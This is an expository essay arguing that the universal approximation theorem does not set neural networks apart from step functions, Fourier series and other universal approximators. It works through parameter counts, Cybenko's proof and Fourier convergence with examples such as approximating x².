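# Why universal approximation does not set neural networks apart: step functions, Fourier series, piecewise-linear regression and the counting of parameters

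## What the theorem says and what people infer from it

Neural networks are the adjustable formulas behind most of today's artificial intelligence. According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) as closely as anyone likes. Researchers proved the first general versions in 1989, and people often cite the theorem in courses, textbooks and blogs to explain why neural networks work so well. But step functions, polynomials, Fourier series (sums of waves) and chains of straight-line segments are much older methods of approximation with the same property, so it is hard to see how the theorem could explain anything peculiar to networks.

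### Targets, errors and networks

A function here is a rule that assigns a number to each input. An input may consist of several numbers, and d is how many there are. For example, a greyscale photograph of 28 by 28 pixels is a single input with d = 784. The target function f is the function to approximate, and its domain is the set of inputs considered. The theorem requires the domain to be bounded, meaning that it fits inside some finite box, and closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. The interval from 0 to 1, including both end points, meets both conditions. On that interval, x² is a convenient target because it is simple enough to approximate by hand.

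The uniform error of an approximation is the largest gap between it and the target anywhere on the domain. If we approximate x² by the line x for x between 0 and 1, the gap is x − x², which is largest at x = ½, so the uniform error is ¼. Lowering the line by ⅛ halves the error, because the gap is then ⅛ at both ends and in the middle, and smaller everywhere else. No straight line does better, because for any line L, the error e(x) = x² − L(x) satisfies e(0) − 2e(½) + e(1) = ½, since the terms from L cancel. That sum can't exceed four times the uniform error, so the uniform error is at least ⅛.

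A parameter is a number that a person or procedure sets to fit the target, so numbers fixed in advance don't count. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height at zero.

A family of functions is a universal approximator if, for every continuous target on a closed bounded domain and every tolerance, it contains a member whose uniform error is within that tolerance. Straight lines are not universal, because none of them comes within 0.1 of x² on all of [0, 1]. The definition is not specific to neural networks, and *Learning Without Training* (2026) states it for any sequence of "hypothesis spaces", meaning any growing supply of candidate functions. Some texts add a condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, admits only families of continuous functions. This excludes step functions even though they can approximate any continuous target to within any tolerance,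 so the broader definition seems better for comparing methods.

A one-hidden-layer network with m units computes

g(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, adds a constant b and applies the activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function that is the same for every unit. The network multiplies the results by weights a₁ to aₘ, adds them up and adds a constant c. A sigmoid activation function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU activation function is max(0, t), which is zero when t is negative and equals t otherwise.

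Each of the m units has d input weights, one constant and one output weight, and the constant c adds one more parameter, so the network has (d + 2)m + 1 parameters in total. The general formula in the survey *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) gives the same number for one hidden layer and one output. A network with a hundred units has 301 parameters when there is one input and 78,601 when the input is the small photograph.

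### The theorem and the order of its parts

The modern form of the theorem applies to any continuous activation function σ of one variable that is not a polynomial. For every number of inputs d, every closed bounded domain, every continuous target f on that domain and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g, with some number of units m and some parameter values, such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x of the domain. The theorem fails if σ is a polynomial, because the network can then only produce polynomials of the same degree or lower, however many units it has.

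In 1989, George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the trio of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the result for sigmoids using quite different techniques (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*). In 1993, Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken found the exact condition under which the result holds. Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* traces the first proof of a version of the result to Laurent Schwartz in 1944.

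In the theorem, the size of the network, m, depends on the target function and the tolerance. Approximating x² to within 0.001 may take a much larger m than approximating it to within 0.1. With one hidden layer, no single size works for every target and tolerance. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, a post from the University of California, San Diego, cites a proof that a fixed number of units falls short even if the user may choose a new continuous activation function for each target. (With a second hidden layer, a fixed size can be enough, but only with an activation function contrived for the purpose, one that has a whole list of polynomials built into its curve.) So "neural networks can approximate anything" is true of the family of all networks taken together, but not of any particular one-hidden-layer network of fixed size.

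The restriction to continuous targets is less limiting than it looks. If a target jumps from 0 to 1, every continuous approximation is off by at least ½ somewhere near the jump, so the uniform error can't shrink to zero. But Sutherland (2025) points out in *Universal Approximation*, a set of graduate lecture notes, that a steep continuous ramp differs from the jump only on a narrow strip. As the strip narrows, the share of inputs that fall in it shrinks toward zero, and so does the average error.

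### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that an approximating network exists, but it leaves out most of what someone would need to know to use one, including its size. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a course for physicists, lists the missing size as one of two gaps. For arbitrary continuous targets, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

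The theorem also gives no way to find the parameters. In practice a computer searches for them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. This search may not find a good setting even when one exists. Sutherland notes that finding the best setting is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit with squared error, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Real networks often train well anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

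The theorem also does not cover data that the network has not seen. Given any finite set of examples and one new input, for any number there is a continuous function that passes through every example and takes that number at the new input. A universal family contains close approximations to each of these functions, so it contains members that agree almost perfectly on the examples and differ widely at the new input. Universality gives no grounds for choosing between them. If anything, it makes the problem worse. Sutherland derives from it that, for yes-or-no classification, no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee near-best predictions whatever the source of the data. This limit applies to every universal family, including polynomials.

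Finally, the theorem applies only inside the domain, so it does not limit the error outside it. A sigmoid network that matches x² closely between 0 and 1 levels off to a constant for large x, because the output of every unit approaches 0 or 1. A ReLU network eventually follows a straight line, and x² outgrows both.

### "Universal, therefore special"

Many people nonetheless take the theorem as an explanation of neural networks' success. Khushee (2021), in *Beginner’s Guide to Universal Approximation Theorem*, offers it as one explanation of why networks are so powerful. Clinton Boys, in a blog post, calls it a candidate for the "Fundamental Theorem of Neural Networks" and thinks it explains their power "beautifully and precisely". *Universal approximation of neural networks*, from the online course provider FutureLearn, more cautiously presents the theorem as one possible justification for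 the way networks seem to solve a wide range of problems "like a panacea". The opening post of *The Universal Approximation Theorem*, a thread on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, describes the theorem as the apparent foundation of all deep learning.

The inference also appears in more technical writing. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) counts the theorem and its quantitative refinements as part of the "theoretical backbone" of the empirical success of deep networks. Marco Tavora, writing for the programming site freeCodeCamp, goes furthest. He starts from a related result, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, by which any continuous function of several variables can be written exactly using sums and compositions of one-variable functions, and concludes that networks owe even their ability to generalise (to do well on new data) in part to this theorem. That can't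 be right as it stands because, as already explained, a good representation can exist without being the one chosen from among the bad ones that fit the same examples.

The more modest versions have a different weakness, which concerns evidence. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. Fever does little to decide between influenza and malaria, since both diseases cause it. In the same way, a property favours one method over its rivals only if the rivals lack it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this exact:

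odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | networks have an advantage) / P(evidence | they have none).

Networks and polynomials are both universal, and this is mathematically certain whether or not networks have some advantage in practice. As evidence for such an advantage, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

DeVore and colleagues write near the start of their survey that universality "cannot be the main reason why neural networks are so effective", because all the families used in numerical approximation have it, including polynomials, splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) and wavelets (short localised waves). To explain how networks are more effective than these, they propose comparing the error each method reaches with a given number of parameters, and how stably a computer can find those parameters. The San Diego post describes universal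 approximation as "a rather boring result" that any sufficiently nice class of functions achieves.

Sutherland adds decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and return a fixed output at the end of each path. Sutherland remarks that one hears "decision trees can do anything!!" less often than the same claim about neural networks, but that it's just as true. In Sutherland's example, the input is any text of at most 128,000 bytes, and the target is the next bit of a very smart human's reply. Some neural network approximates this function, and so does some "really really big" decision tree.

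The objection also appears on forums. In *Gauss meets Deep Learning*, a user named Conwyn shared a comment whose writer finds universality uninteresting because polynomials have it too, and would rather know how networks learn flexible models with very many inputs. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, posted to an AI safety forum, adds to the list of other universal methods Gaussian processes (a statistical method of interpolation) and even lookup tables, which only store answers. Michael Nielsen, who gives a popular account of the theorem in *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, part of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, acknowledges that his construction essentially uses the network to build a lookup table.

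*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) adds a rule-based method to the growing list of universal approximators. Each rule covers a region of the inputs and has its own small formula. The proof requires only that each formula come within ε/4, a quarter of the tolerance, of a given straight-line function on its region. Linear formulas, polynomials, splines and small networks can all do that, so the system is universal with any of them. This suggests how easy universality is to achieve.

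Universality still has some value as evidence, because it separates networks from methods that lack it. The theorem was informative because people once suspected that networks lacked it too. The perceptron, a single threshold unit from 1958, can't represent the exclusive or, a function of two yes-or-no inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". Hutter attributes the first slump in neural network research to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's critique of this limitation. Nielsen considers the theorem important because it settles whether a network can compute a particular function at all, which leaves the question of how to compute it well.

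Universality helps explain how networks can handle tasks as different as translation and image recognition, since a family of models that couldn't represent the required functions would fail however well it trained. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, uses it to justify thinking networks powerful enough, while denying that it guarantees efficiency, successful training or generalisation. Nielsen likewise calls the combination of universality and learning algorithms an attractive mix. But polynomials and trees are also universal, so only the learning algorithms in that mix could be a reason to use networks instead.

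### "Only function approximators"

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that a network is only fitting curves, because it approximates functions as a polynomial or a regression line does. In a post that celebrates the theorem, Boys writes that a mathematician can regard the whole of machine learning as "nothing more than function approximation", with some probability mixed in. Boys doesn't mean this as a put-down, and it is a fair description.

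Describing a neural network as a function approximator can also be useful. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind had a computer learn to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They built on an older method that kept a table of how valuable each action was in each situation. Screens vary too much for a table, so the researchers replaced it with a network, which could estimate values for situations that had never come up before. This step is easy to understand if we think of the network as a function approximator, probably easier than if we think of it as a digital brain.

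People go wrong when they infer from the description that there are things networks cannot do. The philosophers Millière and Buckner call this the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A critic describes a system in less abstract terms, as just linear algebra or next-word prediction, and concludes that it can't be a good model of some mental capacity. They hold that the argument works only with further evidence that a system fitting that description inherently cannot have the capacity.

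"It approximates a function" is true of a straight line through ten points and of a program that plays Go better than any human. It would also be true of a system that did understand language, if someone recorded its replies as a function of what it had read. Because the phrase applies whether or not a system has a capacity such as understanding, it can't be evidence that the capacity is absent, just as universality can't be evidence of superiority when the rivals have it too. The phrase is probably persuasive partly because people picture a polynomial threaded through scattered points and swinging about between them. Whether a network behaves like that between its examples depends on how it is built and trained.

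The theorem is a poor premise for this argument. If the capacity in question consists in giving suitable outputs for inputs, and the mapping is continuous on a closed bounded domain, then some network approximates it as closely as anyone likes. In that case the theorem counts against the critic, because it rules out a limit on what networks can represent. If the capacity involves something further, such as conscious experience or a body, the theorem has no bearing on it. A successful argument of this kind names a function and proves that the system cannot represent it, as in the proof that a perceptron cannot represent exclusive or.

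Arguments about language models often take one of these two forms. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes them as opposite mistakes, taking fluent performance as proof of humanlike understanding and taking next-word prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning at all. It concludes that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the embodiment and lasting learning that humanlike understanding would need. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that attempts to debunk the idea that such models have minds tend to assume what they are meant to show.

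Universality also comes up in the dispute over whether machines can match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that they never will. Their opponents reason that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem is limited in three ways. It doesn't show that training will find the parameters. It applies to fixed functions on closed bounded domains, while the domains of natural systems are open and shifting. It also presupposes that a stable target function exists, which they doubt for human behaviour because they think past behaviour is not an adequate sample of future behaviour.

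Their reply succeeds against the inference it addresses, because if the theorem gave grounds for expecting intelligence from networks, it would give the same grounds for decision trees. But Landgrebe and Smith also concede that, given the theorem, "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", so the impossibility claim depends entirely on their other premises. The first two restrictions apply to polynomials and trees as much as to networks, and they limit what the theorem covers without showing that anything is impossible. The third is more open to dispute. A function can take the whole preceding history as its input, so behaviour that changes with context can still come from a single stable mapping. Sutherland's example illustrates this, since texts of at most 128,000 bytes form a finite set, however varied the conversations in it.

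## Riemann sums and networks of sigmoids

A step function is constant on each of finitely many pieces of its domain and jumps at the breakpoints between them. Most people meet step functions in calculus, when they estimate the area under the graph of f between 0 and 1. We cut the interval into n pieces, replace f by a constant height on each piece and add up the areas of the rectangles. The total is a Riemann sum, and the tops of the rectangles form the graph of a step function. NYU Tandon's course notes *Universal approximators* (2022) use the same picture to begin the proof that networks can approximate functions of one input.

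Universality concerns approximating a function at every point, which is much harder than approximating the area under it, because errors in the area can cancel. If we split [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and approximate x² on each piece by its value at the midpoint, the Riemann sum is 0.3325, less than 0.001 away from the true area of ⅓. But at x = 1 the step function has height 0.95² = 0.9025, so its uniform error is almost 0.1. The area is more accurate because the steps are too high on the left half of each piece and too low on the right half, and these errors nearly cancel. Even the single constant ⅓ gives exactly the right area, though it is off by ⅔ at x = 1. Conversely, a step function that stays within ε of f everywhere on [0, 1] also gives the area to within ε.

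### Why step functions are universal

The proof relies on uniform continuity. For a continuous function on a closed bounded domain and any tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that any two inputs less than δ apart have values less than ε apart. The proof needs a single δ that works everywhere in the domain. The function 1/x for 0 < x ≤ 1 is continuous but has no such δ, because it gets steeper without limit near 0.

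This can't happen on a closed bounded domain. If it did, there would be pairs of inputs closer and closer together whose values differed by at least ε. Some point of the domain would have such pairs arbitrarily close to it, and f could not be continuous there.

Universality follows from cutting [0, 1] into n equal pieces, with n large enough that 1/n is less than δ, and giving each piece the value of f at its left end. Every x is then less than δ from the left end of its piece, so the step function's value at x is within ε of f(x).

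This argument doesn't give the number of pieces needed, because we don't know how δ depends on f. We get a number if we also know that f is never steeper than L in either direction, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. Then f changes by at most L/n across a piece of width 1/n, so left-end heights give a uniform error of at most L/n. If each height is instead midway between the largest and smallest values of f on its piece, the error there is at most half the range, and the bound falls to L/(2n). In both cases the approximation rate, meaning how fast the error falls as the number of parameters grows, is 1/n, so halving the error takes twice as many pieces.

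### The same staircase as a network

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted input plus constant is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Write H(x − t) for a threshold unit that switches on at x = t. If a step function has heights h₁ to hₙ and breakpoints t₁ to tₙ₋₁, a one-hidden-layer network computes it as

g(x) = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁)H(x − t₁) + (h₃ − h₂)H(x − t₂) + … + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁)H(x − tₙ₋₁).

On the third piece, for instance, the first two units are on and the sum is h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂) = h₃. Each jump has one unit, whose output weight is the size of the jump. As *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, the network stores the target's values on the grid by storing their increments.

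Conversely, a network of m threshold units with one input is a step function with at most m + 1 pieces, because each unit changes its output at only one point. The two families therefore contain the same functions, except for the values exactly at the jumps, so saying that these networks are universal is the same as saying that step functions are.

Sutherland, Mukherjee and Talukdar, and Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, all quantify the result in the same way. If the slope of f on [0, 1] is at most L, then ⌈L/ε⌉ threshold units (L/ε rounded up) are enough for a uniform error of at most ε.

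To prove it, let m = ⌈L/ε⌉ and place units at 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, (m − 1)/m. Give the unit at 0 the output weight f(0), and give every other unit the change in f since the previous breakpoint. For any x, let t be the last breakpoint at or before x. The units up to t are on, and their weights add up to f(t). Since x is at most 1/m from t, the error |f(x) − f(t)| is at most L/m, which is at most ε.

The count is slightly higher than necessary. The unit at 0 is on throughout the interval, so the output constant c can replace it. With midway heights as well, ⌈L/(2ε)⌉ − 1 units suffice.

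Lecture slides from the University of Washington take the construction to its limit. If f has a continuous derivative f′, then

f(x) = f(0) + ∫₀¹ H(x − b) f′(b) db.

The unit with threshold b is on only when b ≤ x, so the integral adds up f′ from 0 to x, which gives f(x) − f(0). The formula describes a network with infinitely many units, one for every threshold between 0 and 1. For x², the unit at b has weight 2b. Replacing the integral with a Riemann sum over n evenly spaced thresholds gives back a finite staircase, where f′(b)/n estimates the jump at b.

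Nielsen's visual proof in Neural Networks and Deep Learning arranges the units in pairs. One unit switches on at the left end of a piece with output weight h, and its partner switches on at the right end with output weight −h. Their sum is a bump of height h on the piece and zero elsewhere. In one interactive diagram, the reader drags five bumps, made from ten units, up and down to match a wiggly curve. Where two bumps meet, two units switch on at the same point, so one unit can replace both. After merging, four units and a constant produce the same five steps.

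### From steps to sigmoids

Threshold units are hard to train because their output is flat on both sides of the jump, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) gave the lack of good training algorithms as the reason people used threshold units less than continuous sigmoids. However, a continuous sigmoid can closely approximate a step if it is steep enough.

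The standard sigmoid is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). It equals 0.01 at t = −4.6, ½ at t = 0 and 0.99 at t = 4.6. A unit σ(wx + b) therefore equals ½ at x = −b/w and rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over a distance of 9.2/w. With w = 10, the rise takes up almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. Nielsen suggests w = 1000, which shortens the rise to 0.0092. A bias of −200 then puts the step at x = 0.2.

The weights have to grow because the activation function is fixed. However short the rise, wx + b has to go from −4.6 to 4.6 over it. Monico (2024), in *An elementary proof of a universal approximation theorem*, states this as a lemma. Choosing a low output at the left of two points and a high output at the right gives two linear equations for the weight and the bias, and the weight that solves them is inversely proportional to the distance between the points. Doubling the number of pieces therefore doubles the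 weights needed. Larger weights also make the network more sensitive, since the steepest slope of a unit is w/4 times its output weight. A tiny change in the input near a breakpoint can then move the output by almost a full step.

Inside the transition zones the units are neither fully on nor fully off. Nielsen calls these zones "windows of failure" and handles them by adding together M copies of the network. Each copy approximates f/M, and its breakpoints are shifted slightly so that any x falls in the window of at most one copy. This reduces the error in the windows by a factor of about M.

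With one input and a continuous target, the repair seems unnecessary. Around a breakpoint t, the network's output moves from one height to the next through the values in between. Both heights are within ε of f(t), so those values are too. If the other units are practically on or off, the error in this zone is at most ε plus the small amount by which f changes across it. In fact, the fit can be best at the breakpoints. With 100 equal pieces for x², the sharp staircase jumps from 0.24505 to 0.25505 at x = ½, so it is off by about 0.005 on either side. The sigmoid network's output at that point is 0.25005, which is off by 0.00005.

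### Counting the numbers for x²

Suppose we want to approximate x² to within 0.01 on [0, 1] by a step function. The slope is at most 2, so the error bound L/(2n) equals 1/n, and 100 equal pieces are enough. Ninety-nine are too few, because x² rises by 0.0201 on the last piece, and any constant is off by at least half of that somewhere on it.

Most of the 100 pieces are much more accurate than they need to be. On the first piece, x² rises by only 0.0001. Telgarsky observes that equal spacing uses extra pieces where the function is flat, and that a more careful construction adds a step only when one is needed. For x² we can start a new piece each time the target has risen by 0.02. The breakpoints are then √0.02 ≈ 0.141, √0.04 = 0.2 and so on up to √0.98 ≈ 0.990, and the heights are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. This makes 50 pieces. No step function can achieve the same accuracy with fewer,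 because x² rises by 1 in total and a constant that stays within 0.01 of it can cover a rise of only 0.02.

More generally, the number of pieces depends on the target's total variation V, the sum of all its rises and falls, and V/(2ε) pieces, rounded up, are enough. Sutherland makes the same point about the width of the network.

Choosing the breakpoints for x² reduces the number of pieces from 100 to 50, but the number of parameters only from 100 to 99. With equal pieces, only the 100 heights depend on x². They are the coefficients of a fixed basis, a list of functions chosen before the target is known. Here, each function is 1 on one piece and 0 elsewhere. With chosen breakpoints, the basis is adaptive, so the 49 breakpoints count as parameters along with the 50 heights.

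The saving is large for other targets, such as √x. This function also rises by 1 in total, so 50 pieces of chosen widths again suffice, and they take 99 numbers to specify. Equal pieces would have to be 1/2500 wide because √x is so steep near 0, so they would require 2,500 heights.

The networks that copy the two staircases for x² contain more numbers than the staircases do:

| Breakpoints | Pieces | Numbers in the step function | Units in the network | Weights and biases in the network |
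|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced | 100 | 100 heights | 99 | 298 |
| Chosen for x² | 50 | 50 heights and 49 breakpoints | 49 | 148 |

In the larger network, 99 of the 298 numbers are the same steepness repeated, and another 99 are biases that only encode the equal spacing. None of these 198 numbers depends on x². Fixing them in advance leaves 100 parameters, as many as the step function has. If training adjusts all 298, the network has almost three times as many parameters as the step function, but it can also move its breakpoints. In the smaller network, fixing the steepness leaves 99 parameters, again as many as the corresponding step function has.

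So a network that uses its units as steps has no advantage over a step function. But the figure of 99 units applies only to this construction. A sigmoid network can use its units in other ways, and may then need far fewer of them.

### Many inputs and the lookup table

With d inputs, the pieces become the cells of a grid. Since f is uniformly continuous on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, just as on the interval, we can choose δ so that f changes by at most ε whenever no input changes by more than δ. We then cut the cube into cells of side δ and give each cell the value of f at one of its points. Telgarsky uses this construction to prove that the uniform error is at most ε, so step functions are universal for any number of inputs.

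The problem is that the number of cells, (1/δ)ᵈ, grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. For example, the target could be the average of the squares of the d inputs, which is x² again when d = 1. If no input changes by more than δ, this average changes by at most 2δ, so cells of side 0.01 with midway heights are again enough for a tolerance of 0.01. That means 100 cells for one input, 10,000 for two, and 10²⁰ for ten.

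This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality, a term going back to Richard Bellman. Loureiro (2025), in *Curse of dimensionality & Approximation theory*, introduces it with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Even if we only distinguish dark from light in each pixel, the grid has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and the 60,000 images leave practically all of them empty.

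To evaluate a function of this kind, we find the cell that contains the input and read off its height. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence*, like Nielsen, describes the construction as a lookup table. The height of one cell gives no information about the height of any other, so a table filled in from examples has no entry for a cell without examples, and a network that copies the table has the same defect.

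### One cell from two hidden layers

Turning the table into a network takes more work in several dimensions than in one. A threshold unit with several inputs switches on across a half-space, the region on one side of a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Adding one such unit changes the output everywhere on that side, but we want to change it in only one cell.

A second hidden layer solves this. Suppose there are two inputs and the cell is the square where both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Two first-layer units with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 on the first input, their outputs added with weights 1 and −1, give a vertical strip of height 1. Two more units do the same for the second input and give a horizontal strip. The sum of the strips is 2 on the square where they cross, 1 on the four arms of the cross and 0 elsewhere. A second-layer unit with its threshold at 1.5 is on in the square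 and off elsewhere.

With d inputs, the sum of the strips is d inside the cell and at most d − 1 outside it. Nielsen sets the threshold halfway between, at d − ½. NYU Tandon describes the step as a logical AND, since the unit is on only if every input lies in its interval, but the formula given sets the threshold at d − 1. That is too low for a threshold unit, which would also be on wherever just one input was outside its interval.

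Sigmoids again have to be steep, this time in both layers. If we multiply the strips by 10 and use a sigmoid as the second-layer unit, the output is 0.993 on the square and 0.007 on the arms, which Nielsen rightly calls a pretty good tower. But on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, every point lies on the arms of 198 other crosses, and 198 contributions of 0.007 add up to more than the height of a typical cell. The weights between the layers therefore have to grow with the size of the grid.

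The first layer needs only about d/δ units, because all cells in a row or column share them. The second layer needs one unit for each cell, so the two-input example, with its 10,000 cells, takes roughly 200 units in the first layer and 10,000 in the second.

The transition zones cause more trouble here than with one input. Telgarsky builds each cell's function from ReLU units, making it 1 on the cell and sloping it down to 0 over a narrow margin outside. The neighbouring cell's function is already 1 in that margin, so the heights of the two cells add up and the output can be nearly double what it should be. Narrowing the margins reduces their share of the cube and therefore the average error, but not the largest error, so the theorem bounds only the average. Nielsen's overlapping copies would help, because only a few of them fail at any one point.

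Researchers had universality results for two hidden layers before they had them for one. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) credit Yann LeCun, and Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber, with showing that two hidden layers suffice. In *How Neural Nets Work*, Lapedes and Farber (1987) asked how a network could predict a chaotic time series so accurately, in some applications more accurately than conventional techniques. They argued that it does this by approximating functions, and concluded that neural networks "use quite familiar methods" for their tasks. People enthusiastic about networks were therefore already comparing them with older kinds of approximation when the first universality results appeared.

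### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko had also given a constructive proof with two hidden layers in 1988. The 1989 paper proves that one hidden layer is enough, but without constructing a network. The proof assumes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction.

Suppose, then, that one-hidden-layer networks with a continuous sigmoid σ cannot approach every continuous function on the cube. Sums and multiples of networks are also networks, so the functions that networks can approach form something like a plane through the origin in ordinary space. Measuring along the direction perpendicular to such a plane gives zero for every point on the plane but not for every point in space. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a similar measurement for functions that gives zero for every network but not for every continuous function.

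By another standard result, the Riesz representation theorem, any measurement of this kind consists in spreading positive and negative charge over the cube and integrating the function against it. So there would be a charge μ, not zero everywhere, with

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all weights w and all constants b.

The rest of the proof shows that no such charge exists. As we multiply w and b by a larger and larger factor, the sigmoid approaches a step function while the integral stays zero, so the total charge on one side of the step must be zero. Adding a constant inside σ and varying it shows that the charge on the boundary is also zero. Every half-space therefore has a total charge of zero.

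With one input, the charge to the right of every point is zero, so every interval has zero charge and there is no charge anywhere. With more inputs, positive and negative charge might conceivably balance on every half-space. To rule this out, Cybenko considers functions that depend only on w·x. Taking one half-space away from a parallel one leaves a slab, so every slab has zero charge, and every step function of w·x has zero integral. Step functions can approximate the waves cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), so these also have zero integral. Their integrals, over all w, make up the Fourier transform of μ, and only zero charge has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere. This contradicts the assumption, so the theorem holds.

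The proof improves on the grid by covering any number of inputs with a single hidden layer, bounding the largest error instead of the average, and allowing any continuous sigmoid, even one that is not monotonic. Cybenko extends the result to classification. For any division of the cube into finitely many measurable regions, some network comes within ε of the correct label everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε.

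*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* explains the theorem by sharpening sigmoids into steps and approximating the target with a sum of bumps. That is a fair picture of the one-input case, but the proof uses no bumps, and it uses steps only to test the charge. Much of the reasoning also applies beyond networks. To prove the same result for any family of continuous functions closed under addition and rescaling, it is enough to show that only the zero charge gives a zero integral against every member.

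Because the proof is by contradiction, it does not show how large the network or its weights must be, and Cybenko suspects that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms". In the introduction, he remarks that sums of sigmoid units, viewed as approximators, "merely" generalise approximation by finite Fourier series, rather than presenting them as a new kind of approximator.

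## Fourier series and networks of cosines

The Fourier series with which Cybenko compared networks are weighted sums of waves, and they date from the early 1800s. If f repeats every 2π, its n-th partial sum is

Sₙ(x) = a₀/2 + (a₁ cos x + b₁ sin x) + (a₂ cos 2x + b₂ sin 2x) + … + (aₙ cos nx + bₙ sin nx),

with the coefficients

aₖ = (1/π) ∫ f(x) cos kx dx and bₖ = (1/π) ∫ f(x) sin kx dx,

where both integrals run over one period. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of waves that fit into a period. The frequencies are the same for every target, so the waves form a fixed basis and the only parameters are the 2n + 1 coefficients.

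The formula works because the product of two different waves from the list averages to zero over a period. If f is a sum of these waves, multiplying it by cos kx and integrating removes every wave except cos kx, and what remains gives aₖ. We can therefore calculate each coefficient separately, and adding higher frequencies doesn't change the earlier coefficients. Unlike the height of a step, though, a coefficient affects the approximation almost everywhere.

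### Which sums converge

In 1873 Paul du Bois-Reymond proved that the partial sums of a continuous periodic function's Fourier series can fail to converge at some point.

Sₙ(x) can fail to converge to f(x) because it is a weighted average of the values of f in which some weights are negative. The value at distance y from x has a weight proportional to sin((2n + 1)y/2) / sin(y/2). The weights add up to 1, but the sum of their absolute values grows like log n. A small function whose sign matches that of the weights can therefore have a large Sₙ(x). Lennart Carleson proved in 1966 that, for a continuous function, these failures can only happen on a set of total length zero.

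Lipót Fejér found a way round the difficulty at the start of the twentieth century. Instead of Sₙ, he used the average of the first n partial sums,

Mₙ(x) = (S₀(x) + S₁(x) + … + Sₙ₋₁(x)) / n.

This multiplies the coefficients at frequency k by 1 − k/n, so the high frequencies fade out instead of stopping abruptly. By Fejér's theorem, Mₙ converges uniformly to f for every continuous periodic f.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Fourier Series 2* (2013) gives a short proof. The weight at distance y from x is now proportional to sin²(ny/2) / (n sin²(y/2)), which is never negative, so Mₙ(x) is a true average of values of f. When y is greater than δ, this expression is at most 1/(n sin²(δ/2)), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Practically all the weight then lies within δ of x, where f differs from f(x) by at most ε. As with step functions, the same δ works for every x because f is uniformly continuous.

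Finite sums of sines and cosines can approximate any continuous periodic function as closely as we like, if we can choose the coefficients freely. Using the standard Fourier coefficients up to some frequency and dropping the rest is not always a good choice.

We can make a continuous target f on [0, 1] periodic by reflecting it. Setting f(−x) = f(x) extends it to [−1, 1], where it has the same value at both ends, so repeating it with period 2 creates no jump. The sine coefficients of a function symmetric about zero all vanish, leaving a constant and the cosines cos(kπx). Weighted sums of these terms can therefore approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] to within any tolerance.

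### Jumps, corners and smooth targets

Fourier series approximate jumps badly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gibbs' Phenomenon* uses a wave that is 0 for half of each period and 1 for the other half. The partial sums overshoot the upper level by about 9% of the jump, peaking at about 1.089 however many terms we take, and adding more only moves the peak closer to the jump. Fejér's averages do not overshoot, because an average of values between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1, but they still can't reproduce the jump. A step function reproduces this wave exactly, apart from the values at the jumps.

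The same thing happens if we repeat a continuous but unsuitable target without reflecting it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gibbs Phenomenon* does this with the function x on [0, 1], which then drops from 1 to 0 at the end of every period. Its series is

½ − (1/π)(sin 2πx + (sin 4πx)/2 + (sin 6πx)/3 + …),

and the coefficients fall only as 1/k. At x = 0 and x = 1 every sine is zero, so the sum stays at ½ and the uniform error never drops below ½.

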